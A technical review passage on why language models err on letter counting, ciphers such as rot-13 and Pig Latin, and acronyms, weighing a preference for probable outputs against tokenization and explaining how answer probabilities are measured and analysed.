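Language models became well known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues had eight models count each letter in 10,000 words. Even the most accurate model, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words.

Rare words were no harder than common ones. The rank correlation between errors and word frequency was between −0.05 and 0.02, depending on the model. Errors correlated much more strongly with the number of letter repeats in a word (0.45 to 0.72). The lack of a word-frequency effect agrees with the small effect of rare items in the list experiment. It is not evidence against the frequency account, because that account is about how frequent the answer is, and word frequency is a property of the input.

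Most letters appear in a given word once or not at all, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favour 0 and 1 because they have seen those counts most often. When a letter appeared two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. But counting to a higher number is also harder, so models could equally be failing to add up the repeats. Models made about as many errors when two copies of a letter were in the same token as when they were in different tokens, so splitting words into tokens seems to play a smaller part.

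*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a test that used random strings of 80 to 100 letters made up of z, b, r and e, each of which appeared more than 20 times on average. The error rate varied roughly with how common the counted letter is in English. Differences in how common the totals are as numbers cannot explain this, because the totals were similar for all four letters.

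Leading models now do well on single words, at least when they reason first. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, were mainly interested in how shopping agents respond to persuasion. They used letter counting to check that the models' reasoning setting made a difference. Six models answered five questions 100 times each with reasoning switched off, and 100 times with it on:

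| Question | Correct answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "raspberry" | 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
| w's in "waspbewwy" | 3 | 53.0% | 96.8% |
| w's in "raspberry" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| s's in "laspbelly" | 1 | 77.8% | 100% |
| b's in "baspbebbby" | 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| All questions | | 80.3% | 99.3% |

Without reasoning, the models did better when the answer was 5 than when it was 1, and their accuracy on two questions whose answer was 3 differed by 29 points. The frequency of the answer therefore isn't the main influence, though five questions are too few to rule out a smaller one. The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 33% to 96% with reasoning, while both Claude models scored 100% with or without it. Even with reasoning switched off, the Claude models usually spelled the word out in their visible replies.

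When a model spells out a word, each letter gets its own place, so the model can number the letters. This is much harder in a long row of identical items, because the model can't match a note made halfway through to the item it refers to. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as much text with reasoning on. The near-perfect scores on single words are therefore weak evidence about long lists. The correct answers in those single-word tests were also only 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the tests can't show whether a model that reasons first would still answer 80 for a list of 79.

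## How is the probability of a correct answer measured?

Researchers have to estimate the probability of a string. The estimate depends on which model they use to score the string, what text comes before it, and how they account for its length. Changing any of these can change which of two answers counts as more probable.

### Choosing a model to score the answers

The model under test is the natural one to use for measuring an answer's probability, because any output prior that affects its answers is its own. Anyone can run an open model to obtain the probability of any string. McCoy and colleagues could not do this with GPT-4, so they used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in.

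GPT-2 is much smaller than GPT-4 and learned from older text. The ordinary sentences came from news articles from June 2023, and GPT-2 would give a phrase like "COVID-19 vaccine" a much lower probability than GPT-4 would. GPT-2 may also give too low a probability to a passage that GPT-4 has memorised.

These errors matter little when the answers' probabilities are far apart. The ordinary and shuffled sentences differ by 86 in average log probability, and any reasonable model of English would put them in the same order. Finer rankings, such as those of single words in the acronym test, are less reliable. McCoy and colleagues left out the words GPT-2 ranked lowest in that test, in case a very low score meant the word was odd in some way.

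Random errors in the scores tend to make an effect look weaker, because they put some probable answers in the improbable group and vice versa. Systematic errors can create a false effect. Suppose GPT-2 gives technical terms too low a probability, and the model being tested has trouble deciphering them because of their spelling. Errors caused by spelling would then seem to be caused by low probability. Scoring the same answers with a second model is an easy check.

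When researchers score an answer with the tested model's own probabilities, they must leave out the question. The probability a model gives an answer after reading the question is closer to its confidence, and confidence could predict accuracy even if common answers had no advantage. Chat models are harder to score this way because developers have tuned them to reply to users, so the probability they give to a sentence on its own may be a poor guide to what they tend to write in a reply.

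### Total or per-token log probability

Suppose one correct answer has 10 tokens and a log probability of −30, and another has 20 tokens and a log probability of −50. The shorter answer has a higher total probability, by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. But the longer answer has a higher average log probability per token, at −2.5 compared with −3.0.

The total is the probability of the whole string, so it is the right measure for finding which of several complete answers is the most common. But a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If long answers have low totals and low accuracy, the total will predict accuracy even if probability doesn't affect it.

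The average largely removes this problem, but it can hide a single surprising word, which is the kind of word models often get wrong. If changing one word, as in "Stay here!" to "Stay hero!", makes a 20-token sentence a thousand times less probable, the average changes by only 0.35.

Averages also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between models that divide it differently. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this. McCoy and colleagues' three sets of rot-13 sentences have the same average length, so the total and the average rank the sets in the same order. When lengths can't be matched, it is best to report the total and treat length as a separate factor.

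### Counting strings in a corpus

For short, common strings, a researcher can count how often each appears in a large body of text. McCoy and colleagues did this for the counting experiments, using C4, a public collection of web pages. For their regressions, they took the first million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and calculated each number's share. If 20,000 of those mentions were of 30 (an invented figure), its probability would be 0.02 and its log probability −3.91.

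Counting occurrences doesn't work for sentences, because most sentences appear nowhere else. "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and its shuffled version would both score zero, although the original is clearly more probable. The sentence experiments therefore needed a language model, which can rank strings it has never seen.

Even when the string is a word, a count includes every use of it, whatever the writer meant. In the birthday experiment, McCoy and colleagues counted how often C4 mentioned each public figure, and they had to look up every name on Wikipedia to exclude people who shared a name with someone else. They also tried to estimate how common each cipher is by searching for enciphered versions of everyday words. Moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which appeared in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They gave up this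 method and searched for the names of the ciphers instead, but then had to discard mentions of "ROT2" that referred to a gene.

A public corpus is also a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. One check is to repeat the count in another corpus. McCoy and colleagues counted four variants of Pig Latin in C4 and in the Pile, another large collection, and found the same order of frequency in both.

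### Giving a single word a context

A sentence can stand alone, but a single word rarely makes up a whole text, so its probability depends heavily on what comes before it. McCoy and colleagues put each word into a carrier phrase, a fixed piece of text in which almost any word would fit. Their score was

log P(The word is "WORD") − log P(The word is ")

The first term covers the whole sentence through the closing quotation mark, and the second covers only the text before the word. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the log probability of the word and the closing mark, given the text before them. If the two terms were −24.1 and −11.6, the score would be −12.5, which is a probability of about 1 in 270,000.

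The closing quotation mark shows that the word has ended. Suppose a model gives the token "stop" a probability of 0.001 after the opening mark, but usually continues it to "stopped" or "stopping". If the closing mark follows "stop" only 40% of the time, the complete word "stop" has a probability of 0.0004. Without the closing mark, the measured probability would be 0.001, which includes all the longer words that begin with "stop".

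Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the same phrase to score the answers to a cipher task. Sharing a phrase makes scores comparable across studies, but it does not make them right for every task. In this experiment, the model is answering a prompt about a cipher rather than completing a sentence about a word.

### When the prompt changes which words are probable

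Some of GPT-4's errors suggest that this difference matters. When decoding rot-2, GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time" instead of "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time." In two other sentences, it wrote "how a code breaker worked" instead of "how a city council worked", and "The decryption of a cipher" instead of "The definition of a donor".

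"Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so a general preference for common text would have favoured the correct answer. McCoy and colleagues attribute these errors to the instructions, which contained words such as "cipher" and "decode" and so made related words more likely. They describe this as a failure to keep the instructions separate from the message. One could also describe it as a prior over outputs that depends on the prompt. Either way, GPT-2's score for the sentence does not reflect this influence, because it was computed without the instructions.

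A better measure would be the probability of the answer after the instructions but without the message. Researchers have done something similar in two ways for multiple-choice questions.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, started from the fact that different wordings of one answer share a limited amount of probability. If "computer" and "PC" are both correct, whatever probability goes to "computer" is not available to "PC". When only "PC" is on the list of options, a wrong option can beat it, even if the model strongly favours the right idea. Their correction divides the probability of an answer y after the full question x by its probability after a short, generic prompt from the same kind of task:

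score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | generic prompt)

Take the question "To write an email, she turned on the", with the options "PC" and "light". Suppose a model gives "PC" a probability of 0.02 and "light" 0.03, because most of the rest goes to "computer". Suppose also that "PC" has a probability of 0.001 and "light" 0.06 after the generic prompt "she turned on the". Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives 20 for "PC" and 0.5 for "light", so "PC" has the higher score. This ratio measures how much the question raised the probability of each answer, but it can overrate very rare strings, whose probability may rise a thousandfold and still be negligible.

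A rot-13 message has only one correct decoding. For counting, however, McCoy and colleagues accepted any reply that gave the right number, such as a bare number or a full sentence, so the probability of a correct reply is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings. The frequency of the number in web text is only a rough substitute for that sum.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) kept the whole prompt, including its solved examples, but replaced the input with a content-free one such as "N/A". Any preference for one answer must then come from the prompt or the model. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected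 answer is negative.

This method would capture the influence of words like "cipher" in the instructions, but it is difficult to apply to decoding. In a deterministic task, every input has a correct answer, so no input is free of content. Even "N/A" decodes to "A/N" in rot-13. A string of random letters also has exactly one correct decoding, another string of random letters.

### Inferring a prior from random strings

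Random letters give no information about which shift produced them, because undoing any shift just turns them into other random letters. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, used this to measure which shifts a model favours when it has no evidence.

They made 200 strings of random lowercase letters and told each model that a Caesar cipher, another name for a shift cipher, had produced them. The model had to give the shift as a single whole number from 0 to 25. They did not count the model's replies. They read off the log probability of all 26 possible answers to each prompt and compared every answer with one reference answer:

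yᵢₖ = log P(shift k | string i) − log P(reference shift | string i)

They then assumed that

yᵢₖ = uₖ + δᵢₖ + noise

where uₖ is the model's general preference for shift k over the reference, and δᵢₖ is the evidence for shift k in string i. With random strings, δ is zero. The remaining task is to find the values of u that best fit all 200 prompts, with a mild pull towards equal probabilities. Because δ is zero, this comes close to averaging the 200 values of y for each shift. If the average for a shift of 3 were 2, the model would favour it over the reference by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Rescaling these factors so that they add up to one gives the prior.

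Cheng and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. None spread its probability evenly across the shifts. Both Gemma models concentrated it on a few, mostly small shifts, and the larger one strongly favoured one region of the scale, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. The statistical uncertainty was small for all three models.

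The result shows that models can favour some answers when the input gives no reason to, but not why they do. A model could prefer "3" because it is a common number or because it is a common shift. Asking about the same strings in different words, or asking for an unrelated number, would help to separate these explanations. The answers also differ in length when a model writes numbers digit by digit. The token "1" could then be a complete answer or the start of "13", an ambiguity that the closing quotation mark removes in the carrier phrase.

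This prior is also about shifts rather than decoded messages. It could help explain why a model applies the wrong shift, but not why it writes "here" instead of "hero" when someone has told it which shift to use.

Extending the method to real messages would require values for δ. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with built-in evidence for shifts of 12 and 18, and it recovered the true prior where a plain average did not. But the method needs the evidence as an input, and nobody knows how much evidence a model has extracted from a real message. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also stress that the prior summarises behaviour and that they do not assume the model stores one.

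### Separating probability from other factors

After scoring every answer, researchers need to show that accuracy depends on the score and not on something that varies with it. Most studies start by sorting the answers into groups, or bins, by probability and keeping everything else as similar as possible.

How researchers draw the bins affects what they can conclude. McCoy and colleagues put 400 real words in each of the five groups of acronym answers and left out 40 words between neighbouring groups to keep them distinct. Prabhakar and colleagues spaced five bins evenly along the log probability scale and chose 150 strings for each. They had built the strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so the top bin contains words like "mariner" and "paywall", while the bottom bin contains strings like "xcbrouw". These bins cover a much wider range of probabilities, but the bottom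 bin also differs from the top one because it contains no real words.

Logistic regression deals with the differences that remain. In its formula, p is the probability of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × output log probability + b₂ × input log probability + b₃ × length + …

Each coefficient estimates the effect of one factor when the others stay the same. For example, GPT-4's odds of success on rot-13 were 51 to 49 for ordinary sentences and 13 to 87 for shuffled ones, about a sevenfold difference. The shuffled sentences had a log probability 86 lower. A line through those two points gives a b₁ of about 0.023, so raising the log probability by 10 would multiply the odds by about 1.25. This estimate is rough because it ignores the other factors.

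Regression works well when the factors vary independently. Prabhakar and colleagues enciphered each word with all 25 shifts, so probable and improbable answers were equally common at every shift. Output probability still had a clear effect when their regression included the shift's frequency and the number of steps it requires. Those two factors are harder to separate from each other, because a shift of 1 is both common and easy. Rot-13 helps to separate them because it is the most common shift but the furthest from the original letter in either direction.

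Regression struggles when two factors rise and fall together, as input and output probability do in article swapping. Statisticians call this collinearity. In an ordinary linear regression, the formula for the variance inflation factor (VIF) is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a factor's variation that the other factors can predict. A VIF of 5, the limit that McCoy and colleagues set, means that the other factors predict 80% of it. For logistic regression, this reading is approximate. The values for output probability in GPT-4's results were:

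| Task | VIF | Share predictable from the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | below 1.01 | below 1% |
| Decode rot-13 | below 1.6 | below 38% |
| Translate Pig Latin | 2.69 | 63% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 3.33 | 70% |
| Swap articles | above 10 | above 90% |

The uncertainty of a coefficient grows with the square root of the VIF, so in article swapping it was more than three times as large as it would have been if the factors had been unrelated. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but a better design is usually more effective.

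Regression also fails when a model gets every answer in one condition wrong. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, because no finite value predicts an accuracy of exactly zero. McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared common and rare tasks, so they added a weak assumption that very large coefficients are unlikely.

### What a study should report

A study of output probability should name the exact model that scored the answers and give the full text it scored, including any carrier phrase and punctuation. It should report total log probabilities and lengths in tokens and characters, so that readers can calculate averages themselves. If the scores come from a stand-in model or a corpus, the study should show whether a second model or corpus gives a similar ranking. It should report accuracy in every bin, because a gap between the top and bottom bins could come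 entirely from nonsense strings in the bottom bin. It should also report the variance inflation factor (VIF) for every factor it tries to separate.

Few studies measure the probability of the wrong answers, although this would test the explanation more directly. If a preference for probable text causes an error, the wrong answer should usually be more probable than the correct one. Researchers should compare the probabilities of the two answers both on their own and after the instructions. For example, the wrong answer "decryption" would be less probable than the correct answer "decision" on its own, but it might be more probable after the instructions.

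## Could the way text is split into tokens explain the effect?

Language models process text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, so the word "stay" may reach the model as a single number. The model has to learn from its training text which letters each token contains, and it may not know the letters of rare tokens well. Improbable strings often break into more tokens than ordinary ones, or into rarer tokens. Another explanation for the accuracy gap could therefore be that the model makes more mistakes on improbable answers simply because it spells them badly.

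The cipher words that Prabhakar and colleagues built from a three-letter token and a four-letter token show what the difficulty might be. The splits of the enciphered forms below are only illustrations:

| String | Split into tokens |
|---|---|
| mariner | mar + iner |
| "mariner" in rot-13 | z + ne + vare |
| xcbrouw | xcb + rouw |
| "xcbrouw" in rot-13 | k + po + eb + hj |

To decode the second string, a model has to work out that "ne" stands for "ar", which is not a token of the answer. The answer's tokens are "mar" and "iner". The same problem arises with "xcbrouw", whose tokens are also much less common in English. "Xcb" is the name of a programming library, and "rouw" occurs in Dutch words such as "vrouw" (woman).

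### The number of tokens

Token counts cannot explain the main results, because McCoy and colleagues kept them almost constant across the sets of sentences they compared. In rot-13, the correct answers average 19.7 tokens in all three sets, while the enciphered messages average 46.4 tokens for the ordinary sentences and 46.8 for each of the other two sets. In Pig Latin, the input averages 40.8 tokens and the answer 17.6 in all three sets. The regressions for both tasks also controlled for the number of tokens in the input and the answer, and output probability still had a clear effect.

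The acronym test controls for tokenization even more strictly. Every word in it has seven letters and two tokens, and McCoy and colleagues also matched where each word splits. If the third word of an example splits after its fourth letter, the third word of the corresponding example in every other condition does too.

The number of tokens may matter more in another comparison by McCoy and colleagues. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary rot-13 sentences but encoded only 21%, although the letter mapping is the same in both directions. Decoding produces English and encoding produces gibberish, so they take this as evidence that output probability matters more than input probability. But the gibberish also has more than twice as many tokens as the English.

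Suppose that a model has the same chance of getting each output token right in both directions, and that its errors are independent. A score of 51% on answers of 19.7 tokens implies that GPT-4 gets about 96.6% of tokens right. On answers of 46.4 tokens, it would then be completely correct about 20% of the time, since 0.966 to the power of 46.4 is about 0.20. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

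| Model and task | Decoding | Encoding, predicted from token count | Encoding, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rot-13 | 51% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5, rot-13 | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4, reversal | 97% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, reversal | 74% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-4, Pig Latin | 83% | 65% | 39% |

For rot-13, the number of tokens predicts the results of both models almost exactly. The close match may be partly luck, because a model's errors are unlikely to be independent, but it makes the rot-13 comparison weak evidence about output probability. Reversal is better evidence because the number of tokens barely changes with the direction, yet both models did worse when they had to write the reversed sentence. Pig Latin falls in between, though it is harder to interpret because turning a word into Pig Latin and turning it back are different operations.

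None of this affects the comparison between ordinary and improbable answers. Those answers have the same number of tokens, so the calculation would predict 51% for both.

### The same tokens in a different order

Sentences with the same number of tokens can still differ in how common those tokens are. The substitute words in the second set of sentences were improbable in context, and some were probably rarer in general than the words they replaced. The third set removes this problem, because each shuffled sentence contains the same words as its unshuffled version. GPT-4's tokenizer separates text at spaces before it splits up the words, so shuffling changes only the order of the tokens. The enciphered versions of the two sentences also contain the same tokens in a different order.

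Rare or poorly learned tokens therefore cannot explain a fall in accuracy between the second set and the third. Accuracy did fall between those sets in reversal and Pig Latin, where McCoy and colleagues report that both models were more accurate when the output was more probable. For example, GPT-4 correctly produced "True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings", but failed when the answer was the same nine words in a jumbled order. For rot-13, they give the middle set's score only in a plot, so it is harder to tell how much of the fall came from shuffling.

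Sentences with equal numbers of tokens under one tokenizer may have unequal numbers under another, and McCoy and colleagues note that they would need new datasets to test a model with a different tokenizer. Shuffling avoids this problem for any tokenizer that separates words at spaces.

A shuffled sentence contains rare sequences of tokens, even if each token is common. Such a sequence is an improbable string, so attributing lower accuracy to it is another way of describing the effect of output probability.

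The results look different when the three sets of sentences are the input and the models encode them in rot-13. The table also gives the average edit distance, which is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer:

| Sentences to encode | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 edit distance | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-3.5 edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.9 | 2% | 24.2 |
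| Words replaced | 10% | 9.8 | 3% | 24.0 |
| Words replaced and shuffled | 11% | 10.4 | 5% | 38.5 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 21% to 10% when the words changed and did not fall further when their order changed. This suggests that the words caused the difficulty, perhaps because GPT-4 had learned the spelling or the enciphered form of the less common ones less well. The evidence is thin, however. With 100 sentences in each set, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in thirty. GPT-3.5 also showed the opposite pattern, as its edit distance hardly changed when the words changed but rose sharply when they were shuffled.

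### Do models know how their tokens are spelled?

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, which might make letter puzzles an unfair test, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether both models could spell. They randomly chose 1,000 lowercase words that are each a single token in GPT-4's tokenizer. The prompt asked the model to list each word's letters in order, separated by spaces, so it had to break up the token. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of the words correctly, and its only mistake was "beckend" for "backend". GPT-3.5 scored 98.1%, or 99.8% after counting as correct the 17 answers whose only error was using hyphens instead of spaces.

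A model can learn spelling without seeing letters because its training text contains indirect evidence about them, such as rhymes, typing errors and words spelled out. Some of this knowledge is in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* reports tests on GPT-J, an older open model, in which a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, could detect whether a token contained a particular letter. Experiments that altered this information showed that the model uses it in tasks involving letters.

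If GPT-4 were as accurate on every token in an enciphered message as it was on the test words, it would misread at least one token in about 5% of messages. But it failed on 49% of the ordinary sentences and 87% of the shuffled ones.

But the test words were a favourable sample because they were all complete English words, whereas an enciphered message consists mostly of fragments that a model rarely has to spell. The test also let the models write the letters out one by one. A model that decodes a message directly has to use the letters without writing them down first, and then find tokens that spell the answer. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that these models may find it harder to access letters than a system that receives every character separately, and that this could make tasks like rot-13 harder.

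Another experiment suggests that letters are part of the difficulty. Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 an equivalent task in which the messages were sequences of numbers and each step was a simple sum. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the numbers and much less accurate on the letters, although it wrote out intermediate steps in both cases. This may be because GPT-4 has trouble with spelling, or because it is better at arithmetic than at counting through the alphabet.

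Poor access to letters would explain why models make mistakes, but not why the mistakes favour ordinary text. In the test with one altered word per sentence, GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and "otters" into "others". A model that could not tell "owl" from "own" by their letters should make the opposite mistake just as often. Yet GPT-4 often restored the ordinary word, and decoded about half of the unaltered sentences perfectly. A model might prefer "own" because it is a more common token, but that preference would itself be an output prior.

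### Nonsense words and unusual tokens

The tokenization explanation is more plausible for tests on single words, because a rare word usually consists of rare tokens. Developers normally fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and they may base it on a different sample of text, so some tokens can be almost absent from the training text. The model then has little chance to learn what these under-trained tokens mean, how to spell them or when to produce them.

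Prabhakar and colleagues matched their words in length and number of tokens, but not in how common the tokens were. Their examples from the least probable group are "xcbrouw", "jsxrouw" and "levjspx". "Xcb", "jsx" and "jspx" are programming terms. Training text includes a lot of code, so these tokens may not be under-trained, but training does little to teach a model their spelling. Two of the three examples end in "rouw", so if GPT-4 handled that token badly, it could lower the score on several words.

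One could control for tokenization by swapping tokens between common words, so that "mariner" and "paywall" become "marwall" and "payiner". These are nonsense words made of the same tokens as the real ones, if the tokenizer splits them in the same places. If GPT-4 decoded "marwall" about as well as "mariner", the low scores on "xcbrouw" would probably be due to its tokens. If "marwall" were nearly as hard as "xcbrouw", the tokens would matter little. A simpler check would be to ask the model to spell each word first and exclude the words it misspells.

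How the enciphered words split is a smaller problem in this experiment. Each answer appeared at all 25 shifts, and its enciphered forms would split in many different ways, so an unlucky split at one shift should average out over the others. The regression also included the log probability of the enciphered text, which tends to fall as a string breaks into more and rarer tokens, and this log probability had no significant effect. The check is only approximate because the scores came from GPT-2, whose tokenizer splits words differently from GPT-4's.

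The acronym test may depend on spelling more than the other tasks in the main study. GPT-4 swapped two letters when it answered GAMENIL instead of GAMELIN, and it also wrote UNCLEAR, a much more familiar word, as UNCLERA. Both errors look like failures to find tokens that spell the required letters. The tokens in GAMELIN are also probably rarer than those in STOPPED, which could account for some of GPT-4's nine-point gap.

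GPT-3.5 was also less accurate when the words in the prompt were rare, as in "trapelo ottaway amiably scholle troiani esqueda royster", whose first letters spell TOASTER. The answers were equally common words whether the prompt words were rare or common, so the probability of the output cannot explain the difference. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at identifying the first letter of some of the rarer tokens. The rarity of the prompt words had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy.

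### Tasks where the form of the text matters

In some tasks, the form of the input changes a model's accuracy even though the correct answer stays the same. McCoy and colleagues gave models 100 multiplication problems in four formats: digits, lowercase words, uppercase words, and words in alternating capitals, such as "eIgHt HuNdReD". The models always answered in digits. GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly among the first three formats, but its accuracy with alternating capitals differed significantly from its accuracy with each of the others.

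Alternating capitals break familiar words into unusual fragments, but they are also rare in text, so the result could reflect either tokenization or input probability. Writing a word entirely in capitals often changes how it splits too, yet neither model's accuracy differed significantly between lowercase and capitalized words. An unfamiliar split therefore does not always cause difficulty. Recent models' performance on random letters also suggests this, since they copy them almost perfectly even though random strings break into irregular fragments. However, a model can copy tokens without knowing their letters.

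Tokenization can also make some arithmetic answers harder than others. GPT-4's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes, starting from the left. It splits 371457 (831 × 447) into 371 and 457, which separates the thousands from the other digits. But it splits 56088 (123 × 456) into 560 and 88, so the first token combines the thousands with the hundreds digit. A five-digit answer could therefore be harder than a six-digit one even if both numbers are equally common. Studies of output probability in arithmetic should compare answers with the same number of digits.

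This problem does not affect the counting experiment, because each whole number from 1 to 100 is a single token in GPT-4's tokenizer. The lists could still split unevenly, since several copies of a letter may merge into one token. Dai and Fan's experiment with different separators showed that the way a list is written can greatly change how far a model can count. But GPT-4 was also more accurate on frequent totals such as 30 when it counted lists of different words, which cannot merge in this way.

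The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, one split into tokens and the other into individual bytes (one for each ordinary English letter), and compare their errors on the same ciphers. If tokenization causes the probability gap, the byte-level model should not have one. If an output prior causes it, the gap should remain, because a byte-level model also learns that "own" is more likely than "owl" after "a bridge of their".

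DeepSeek-OCR reads text as images, which no tokenizer splits up, but it still replaced unexpected words with more ordinary ones. This kind of error therefore does not require the input to be split into text tokens. However, the system writes its answers in tokens, so tokenization could still affect its output.

### How much tokenization can explain in each task

| Task | Possible contribution of tokenization to the gap |
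|---|---|
| Swap articles | Very little, because all four versions of the ordinary sentences use the same words and GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 5% to 83% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | Very little, because the model only has to move whole words and shuffling does not change their tokens |
| Translate Pig Latin | Some of the fall caused by replacing words, but not the further fall caused by shuffling them |
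| Decode rot-13 sentences | Probably a large part of the overall difficulty, but only a small part of the gap |
| Decode single nonsense words | Possibly a substantial part, because the improbable words use unusual tokens |
| Form acronyms | Possibly a substantial part of GPT-4's small gap |
| Count to familiar numbers | None through the length of the answer, since every total is one token |

Tokenization and a preference for probable text can also contribute to the same mistake. One example may be GPT-4 answering "trust" instead of "rust" when decoding Pig Latin. The Pig Latin forms of the two words differ by a single t, which a model with poor access to letters could easily miss. Tokenization would then have left GPT-4 unsure which word was meant, and a preference for probable text would have led it to choose "trust", because "yet with trust" is a more common phrase than "yet with rust".

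## Is it rational for a model to lean towards probable answers?

When a reader can't tell whether a smudged word is "rust" or "trust", it is sensible to choose the one that makes more sense in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models are more accurate when the correct answer is probable, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with what was already likely.

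### Bayes' rule applied to a cipher

Let x be the enciphered message and a be a possible answer. The best answer is the one with the highest probability given the message, which is

P(a | x) = P(x | a) × P(a) / P(x)

The prior, P(a), is how plausible the answer is before anyone sees the message. The likelihood, P(x | a), is how well the answer accounts for the message. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The best answer is therefore the one that maximises P(x | a) × P(a).

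If a decoder has mastered rot-13, the likelihood alone determines its answer. "Stay hero!" becomes "Fgnl ureb!" with a probability of 1, and every other sentence does so with a probability of 0. Multiplying by the prior leaves the wrong answers at zero, however common they are. But McCoy and colleagues argue that a neural network's estimates of the likelihood are unlikely to be perfect. If the network assigns "Stay here!" even a small likelihood, that sentence's much larger prior can make it the most probable answer.

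They use the same reasoning to explain why output probability should matter more often than input probability. The prior over answers matters whenever the answer is at all uncertain. A rare input causes trouble only when a model has to learn each input separately and cannot generalise to new ones. Recalling birthdays is such a task, and the probability of the name had a large effect on all five models.

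### When "own" is a better guess than "owl"

When the hidden sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended its answer with "own". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so the two differ by one letter.

Suppose that a decoder misreads each letter with probability ε, and that a misread letter is equally likely to become any of the 25 others. If the word is "owl", the decoder reads "owl" with probability (1 − ε)³. If the word is "own", it reads "owl" only by getting two letters right and mistaking the third for an l, which has a probability of (1 − ε)² × ε/25. Suppose too that "own" is 10,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of this sentence. Once the decoder has read "owl", the odds that the word is really "own" are

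10,000 × (ε/25) / (1 − ε) = 400 × ε / (1 − ε)

These odds are above one when ε is more than 1/401, or about 0.25%. A decoder that gets letters wrong more often than that should answer "own", even though it read "owl".

Suppose 10,000 messages end in "own" and one ends in "owl". A decoder that misreads 1% of letters, each as a random other letter, will turn about four of the 10,000 into "owl", and it will probably read the real "owl" correctly. So when it reads "owl", the word is actually "own" about four times out of five.

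The table gives the chance that the word is "own" at several error rates, assuming that there are no other candidates. It also shows how many times more probable than the literal reading another answer has to be before it becomes the better guess:

| Misread letters | Chance of "own" after reading "owl" | Advantage needed if one letter differs | Advantage needed if two letters differ |
|---|---|---|---|
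| 0.1% | 29% | 24,975 | 624 million |
| 0.25% | 50% | 9,975 | 99.5 million |
| 1% | 80% | 2,475 | 6.1 million |
| 5% | 95% | 475 | 226,000 |

Each extra letter of difference multiplies the advantage in probability that a wrong answer needs, so only wrong answers very similar to the correct one are likely to be chosen over it. This would explain why models copy random letters so well. A string of ten random letters might differ from the nearest English word in seven places. At a 1% error rate, that word would have to be more than 10²³ times as probable as the random string, and its actual advantage is probably far smaller.

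GPT-4 probably misread letters often enough for "own" to be the better guess. If its rot-13 sentences had about 80 letters each and its errors were independent, its 51% score on ordinary sentences implies that it misread about 0.8% of letters, and its 13% score on shuffled ones implies about 2.5%. The prior raises the first score and lowers the second, so the error rate without the prior may lie between the two figures. These estimates are rough because one wrong word usually contains several wrong letters, but both are well above 0.25%.

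A preference for probable text is rational only if its strength matches the real error rate. A decoder that misreads one letter in a thousand but behaves as if it misread one in a hundred would answer "own" in this example and be wrong 71% of the time.

### Sentences with one implausible word

If a preference for probable text causes the errors, the wrong answers should be predictable. To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each sentence to a grammatical but implausible word at most two letter edits away. For example, "I will not give up even for a moment" became "I will not give up even for a monument", and a "big responsibility" became a "beige" one.

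When decoding the altered sentences from rot-13, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the original sentence, which the researchers call the regularised answer, more often than the correct one. The same was true when the researchers scored only the changed word and ignored mistakes elsewhere in the sentence.

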